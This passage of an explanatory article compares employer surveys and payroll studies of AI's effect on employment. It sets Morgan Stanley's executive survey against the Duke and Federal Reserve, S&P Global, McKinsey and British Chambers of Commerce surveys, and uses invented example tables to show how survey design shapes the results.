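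The link between AI investments and layoffs has similar limits. Both could have risen simply because talking about AI became fashionable, and the companies themselves supplied the label "AI layoffs". The study therefore gives good reason to doubt stated motives without showing how many of the cuts AI really caused. (The 90% in the Fortune headline comes from a separate survey in which Ma took no part, as Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, makes clear.)

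### Comparing adopters with similar firms

A stronger design would follow firms' payrolls and leave executives' opinions out of the calculation. Researchers would match each AI-adopting firm with one that had not adopted AI but had the same industry, country and size, similar wages, and similar growth in sales and jobs beforehand. They would then compare how employment changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

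effect of AI = percentage change in jobs at adopters − percentage change in jobs at matched non-adopters

The figures below are invented.

| | Jobs before adoption | Jobs a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adopters | 10,000 | 9,400 | −6% |
| Matched British non-adopters | 10,000 | 9,700 | −3% |
| Estimated effect in Britain | | | −3 points |
| American adopters | 10,000 | 10,400 | +4% |
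| Matched American non-adopters | 10,000 | 10,500 | +5% |
| Estimated effect in the US | | | −1 point |

British adopters lost 600 jobs, while similar firms without AI lost 300, perhaps because of the payroll tax. The estimated effect of AI is the difference, a loss of 300 jobs, or 3%. American adopters grew, but similar firms without AI grew faster, so the estimated effect there is a small loss, even though the adopters' executives might well report that AI had created jobs. Payroll data also capture posts that nobody refilled, since the person who left is no longer on the payroll.

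The calculation assumes that, without AI, the two groups would have changed at the same rate. Researchers can check whether their rates matched in earlier years. If the British adopters had already been shrinking by two points a year more than the other group, only one of the three points could be attributed to AI. Most of the firms in Morgan Stanley's survey had already adopted AI by October 2023, so this check would require their payrolls from before then.

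Matching can still leave the estimate biased. If adopters win customers from the comparison firms, those firms shrink because of AI too, and the estimate makes AI look less harmful to jobs than it is. Firms may adopt AI because they are in trouble or about to expand, which would also bias the estimate.

A comparison of this kind by the payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs illustrates the last problem. It covered nearly 22,000 firms and used firms that adopted AI later as the comparison group, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Employment at the third of adopters that spent most on AI grew 10.2% in the two years after they began spending, mainly in entry-level jobs. The lower-spending groups had no statistically significant change in employment.

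The heaviest spenders paid an average of only $33 per employee a month. At that rate, a firm with 50 employees would spend about $20,000 a year on AI, and it then added five staff. Firms that already planned to grow probably bought AI tools along with everything else, since so little software is unlikely to have caused so much hiring. Asking their executives about those plans would help show whether this is right.

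## How other employer surveys measure AI's effect on jobs

Other researchers surveyed employers about AI and jobs at almost the same time as Morgan Stanley, and most of those employers reported little or no effect. The surveys differ in who answered, whether firms without AI took part, and what kind of figure they produced, so some results need converting before they can be compared with the bank's 4%.

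Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta regularly survey American finance executives in The CFO Survey. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) analysed 734 responses, most of them from the survey's panel. The respondents included firms that did not use AI. The question began "Over the last 12 months, how has your firm's use of AI affected" and then listed outcomes (Apollo, *How has your firm's use of AI affected your firm?*, 2026). For each outcome, including total employment, executives chose one of seven bands, from a decrease of more than 10% to an increase of more than 10%. The researchers gave each band a typical value and averaged the answers. For 2025, the average reported change in employment due to AI was −0.01% at both large and small firms.

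Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how adopting AI had affected "the number of employees in your business over the past three years". The executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted any change above 5% as 7.5% and any smaller change as 2.5%. More than 90% of firms reported no effect.

S&P Global asked companies about AI in its Purchasing Managers' Index survey, a regular gauge of business conditions. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026) reported in *The AI and labor landscape 2026* that the share of firms that lost jobs because of AI over the past 12 months was five percentage points higher than the share that gained jobs because of it. A year earlier, the two shares had been equal.

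For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed people at every level of seniority, including employees who don't manage anyone. It received 1,719 responses, from 97 countries according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey put the question about jobs only to the 1,521 respondents whose organisations used AI, and 14% of them said AI had reduced their organisation's headcount over the past year.

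The best comparison for smaller British firms is *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026), from the University of Essex and the British Chambers of Commerce. It uses 672 responses to the Chambers' annual business survey, 84% of them from firms with 1 to 250 employees. The researchers asked respondents that used AI, "has your workforce size changed as a direct result of AI?"

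| Survey | Who answered | Firms without AI | Period covered | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 935 executives in five countries, October 2025 | Excluded | 12 months | Percentage of jobs | −4% |
| Duke and Federal Reserve | 734 American finance executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Included | 12 months | Percentage of jobs, in bands | About zero |
| Central-bank and university panels | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | Included | Three years | Percentage of jobs, in bands | UK −0.14%, US −0.09%, Germany +0.07%, Australia +0.32% |
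| S&P Global | Private-sector firms in at least 12 countries, autumn 2025 | Probably excluded | 12 months | More or fewer employees | Net balance of −5 points |
| McKinsey | 1,521 people at organisations using AI, May to June 2026 | Excluded | 12 months | Percentage of jobs, in bands | 14% report fewer employees, 8% more |
| British Chambers of Commerce | 331 British firms using AI, January to February 2026 | Excluded from this question | 12 months | Percentage of jobs, in bands | Over 90% report no effect |

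### Ten firms, four results

S&P Global's −5 and Morgan Stanley's −4% look like much the same finding, but S&P Global's figure is a net balance, which counts firms and ignores how many jobs each one gained or lost:

net balance = share of firms reporting more employees − share reporting fewer

A balance of −5 could mean that 5% of firms cut staff and none added any, or that 45% cut and 40% added. Each firm that cut staff could have cut one job or half its workforce.

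The ten firms below are invented, and AI caused every change.

| Firm | Jobs at the start | Eliminated or unfilled | Hired | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | −80 (−8%) |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0 | −20 (−10%) |
| C, D and E, each | 25 | 0 | 1 | +1 (+4%) |
| F | 125 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| G, H, I and J, each | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 1,500 | 130 | 33 | −97 |

Researchers could truthfully summarise that year in any of these ways:

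| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net balance | 30% of firms grew, 20% shrank | +10 points |
| Share of firms cutting jobs | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Average of the firms' percentage changes | (−8 − 10 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 10 | −0.6% |
| Net percentage of all jobs lost | 97 ÷ 1,500 | 6.5% |

The net balance is positive because three small firms each hired one person, even though two larger firms cut 100 jobs between them. S&P Global would report a gain from AI, while McKinsey would report that a fifth of organisations had cut staff. Morgan Stanley would report a small loss if it averages firms' percentages, as its published results suggest.

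Firm F removed ten posts and hired ten people, so an executive asked only whether the workforce had changed would answer no. Morgan Stanley's survey would record job losses of 8% and hiring of 8%. Offsetting changes like these could lead executives to report large gross losses in one survey and "no effect" in another. Such changes can't explain a gap between the surveys' net figures, because F's net change is zero in both.

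### Does leaving out firms without AI explain the gap?

Two of the other surveys included firms without AI, but Morgan Stanley's did not. Leaving those firms out should make the bank's figure larger, though not by much, based on an estimate from the other surveys.

In the *Internet Appendix* (2026) by Baslandze and colleagues, firms that had invested in AI reported an average employment change of −0.10% in 2025, while firms that had not invested reported +0.09%. AI is unlikely to have added many jobs at firms that spent nothing on it, so the second figure gives some idea of the noise in such answers. Among the British firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, 71% used AI. If all of the 0.14% loss occurred at those firms, their average loss was only 0.2% over three years.

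Tinkoff and colleagues put their question only to AI users, and their bands allow a rough conversion into jobs. Of all respondents, 8% reported a decrease of 3% to 10%, 4% a decrease of 11% to 20%, and 2% a larger one. Using 6.5%, 15.5% and 25% as typical values, the organisations that cut staff lost about 12% of their jobs on average. Another 8% of respondents reported an increase. If those organisations grew by 12% on average, the net change across all respondents was about −0.7%:

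(8% − 14%) × 12% ≈ −0.7%

McKinsey's "little or no change" option, which 66% of respondents chose, could include small losses. Even if all of those organisations had lost 2% of their jobs, the average change would be only about −2%, half of Morgan Stanley's figure.

S&P Global's balance probably covers only AI users as well. De Lima and colleagues don't state the base, but they report a productivity balance of +59 points for the coming year when only 28% of firms planned to invest in AI. A balance that high would be close to impossible if firms without AI were in the calculation, since nearly all of them would report no effect. (The published employment balances for manufacturing, −7, and services, −6, are both below the overall −5, presumably because S&P Global weighted them differently.)

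### The British figures

The evidence for Britain is unusually consistent. The ONS found that 6% of businesses using AI had cut headcount and 1% had increased it, a net balance of −5. S&P Global's balance for the UK was −6. Bharier and colleagues found headcount cuts at about a fifth of the 65 firms with AI tools built for their own organisation and at 3% of the 298 firms using only generic tools such as ChatGPT, which works out at about 6% of all the firms using AI.

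This makes Morgan Stanley's British result very hard to apply to ordinary firms that use AI. If only 6% of those firms cut jobs, the average loss would be 6% even if every firm that made cuts had closed. Morgan Stanley reported an average loss of 8% after subtracting hiring. Its British firms must therefore have been very different from most British firms using AI, or their executives must have been answering a different sort of question.

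Some of the difference is surely real. The contrast between custom and generic tools supports Fletcher's view that cuts come with deeper use of AI, and it holds after Bharier and colleagues control for size, industry and region. They note that firms already planning cuts might buy custom tools to make them. But almost all the reductions at firms with custom tools were "slight", or 1% to 10% of staff. If a fifth of the firms with custom tools had each lost the full 10%, the average loss across that group would be 2%. Most of the Chambers' respondents were small, and small firms in Morgan Stanley's survey reported gains, so the bank's 8% may come largely from bigger companies, of which the Chambers' survey included few.

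The Essex researchers' survey also suggests that retraining, which was common at Morgan Stanley's firms, can accompany job cuts. Among AI users in the Essex survey, 14% of firms planning AI training expected to reduce headcount, compared with 4% of firms with no such plans.

### Sample, wording and timing

Timing explains little of the difference between the surveys' results. Four of the five other surveys took place within about four months of Morgan Stanley's, so executives would have been describing mostly the same period. McKinsey's took place later, when AI was more capable and more widely used, so it should have found larger effects. In April 2026, a month before McKinsey began, AlphaWise found a 5% net job loss in its second set of industries.

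The period in the question matters more for Yotzov and colleagues, who asked about three years. Executives could have forgotten early changes over that time, but a longer period also gives AI more time to affect staffing, so the study's smaller result is surprising.

The choice of five industries doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. British transport and storage firms told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had reduced their employment by about 0.4% over three years. Fletcher's figure for European transportation companies was 3% in one year. The industry definitions differ, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

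Firm size could matter more. In several surveys, as in Morgan Stanley's, larger firms reported or expected worse effects on employment than smaller ones. S&P Global's balance for large firms was −8 over the past year and −13 for the year ahead, while small and medium-sized firms expected gains. In the Duke and Federal Reserve survey, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, and smaller firms expected a gain of 0.08%. Morgan Stanley's finding that small firms add jobs while larger ones cut them is therefore easier to believe than its percentages. It found a 15% loss at firms with 501 to 1,000 employees, whereas the large American firms in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey reported almost no change for 2025.

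A survey about AI, like Morgan Stanley's, is more likely than a general business survey to attract executives with something to report. Most of the other researchers added AI questions to general business surveys whose respondents were already used to taking part. McKinsey's survey was also about AI, and 14% of its respondents reported job cuts, over twice the share among the Chambers' AI users. But the organisations in McKinsey's survey were much larger on average, which could also explain the difference.

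The Duke and Federal Reserve researchers publish enough to judge this risk. The response rate for their main survey was 24% across the whole panel, and 45% among executives who had taken part at least once in the previous two years. For national estimates, they weighted firms to match the American mix of industries and firm sizes, and gave more weight to firms with more employees. They estimated an expected loss of about 502,000 jobs to AI in 2026, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% confidence interval from about 262,000 to 741,000.

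Question wording is the most likely reason for any large difference between Morgan Stanley's results and those of the other surveys, although nobody can confirm this without the bank's questionnaire. The other surveys asked for one overall effect and offered an answer such as "no change". The executives Morgan Stanley surveyed probably answered separate questions about eliminated positions, unfilled positions and hires. An executive who would have chosen "no change" for the whole firm might still have entered a few per cent for each. The bank's public descriptions of the survey don't give the share of firms that reported no change, which would be the easiest figure to compare with the other surveys.

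The surveys may also differ in how directly AI had to cause a change. The Chambers asked about changes that were a "direct result" of AI, which is a stricter test than Fletcher's "contributed to".

The productivity answers suggest that something raised all of Morgan Stanley's figures, including the favourable ones. The bank's respondents reported an average productivity gain of 11.5%, while finance executives in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey reported 1.8% for 2025. The researchers got only 0.6% when they calculated productivity from the effects those executives reported on revenue and employment. Yotzov and colleagues found 0.29% over three years. Gloom about jobs alone would not explain why Morgan Stanley's productivity figures were so high. Heavy AI users might report large effects of every kind, and so might executives filling in a form that prompted them to give large percentages.

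Some executives may also have reported planned job losses as if they had already happened. An executive whose firm had approved a plan to leave posts unfilled could easily have counted some of those posts as lost before anyone had left. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both times, so a change of respondents doesn't explain the gap. By 2026, the share expecting cuts had risen to 39%. Even so, British executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment by only 1.4% over the next three years, so confusing plans with results could not by itself produce an 8% loss in one year.

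Britain had the worst result in both Morgan Stanley's survey and Yotzov and colleagues' survey. It also had the worst of the balances that S&P Global published for countries Morgan Stanley surveyed. This agreement makes it more likely that AI has affected staffing somewhat more in Britain than in the other countries, although the differences in Yotzov and colleagues' survey are tiny. The results for Japan are less consistent. Morgan Stanley reported a 7% loss there, nearly as large as Britain's, but S&P Global described AI's effect on Japanese employment as broadly neutral. The two surveys covered different firms and used different units. As the ten-firm example shows, a neutral balance can coexist with a large loss of jobs if the firms that cut are bigger or cut more deeply, but it is unknown whether that happened in Japan.

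Differences in question wording, firm size and experience with AI could each explain part of the gap between Morgan Stanley's results and those of other employer surveys. Nobody has published data showing how much each contributes, and the rest of the gap has no established explanation.

### What Morgan Stanley's economists found

Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs*, published on 14 April 2026, reached a much less alarming conclusion. The bank's economists studied American unemployment and payroll data and transcripts of companies' earnings calls instead of surveying executives. They found early, narrow signs of displacement and little evidence of widespread job losses.

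The clearest signs of AI's effect were among workers aged 22 to 27. Since 2023, the largest increases in their unemployment had come in jobs with high exposure to AI, including those of accountants, judicial clerks and analysts. But unemployment always rises more in some occupations than in others when the economy slows. After the economists adjusted for those differences across exposed groups, AI's effect appeared limited. The evidence for young workers also weakened when the economists replaced the usual measures of exposure with the bank's own measures of which jobs AI can automate. Payroll employment remained strong even in highly exposed industries.

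The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The economists studied the United States, the one country where the survey found a net gain. If AI had led American adopters to increase their employment by 2%, American payroll data should not show mass layoffs. By the earlier calculation, a gain of that size at every firm using AI would have raised total employment by less than 1%, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of interest rates, immigration and ordinary growth.

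Job losses like those reported in Britain could also occur while unemployment stays steady, because people who leave for jobs elsewhere are still working even if nobody replaces them. The losses hurt whoever would have filled the empty posts, often someone just starting out. This would fit the survey, in which entry-level positions were the most likely to disappear, and the signs of trouble the economists found among workers in their twenties. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms forecasting AI-related staff reductions expected about two-thirds of them to come from hiring fewer people.

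The April analysis is compatible with the survey's results but doesn't confirm them. It contains no British or Japanese data, so it can't be used to test the survey's largest losses. It also couldn't be used to distinguish a 2% gain at American adopters from no change.

The earnings calls resemble a survey more than the economists' other evidence does, because they record what executives say. Companies mentioned "displacement" in connection with AI more often than "job creation", which was more worrying than the payroll data. Diego Anzoategui, one of the economists, said the trend should be read as "directional, not definitive proof of incremental job losses".
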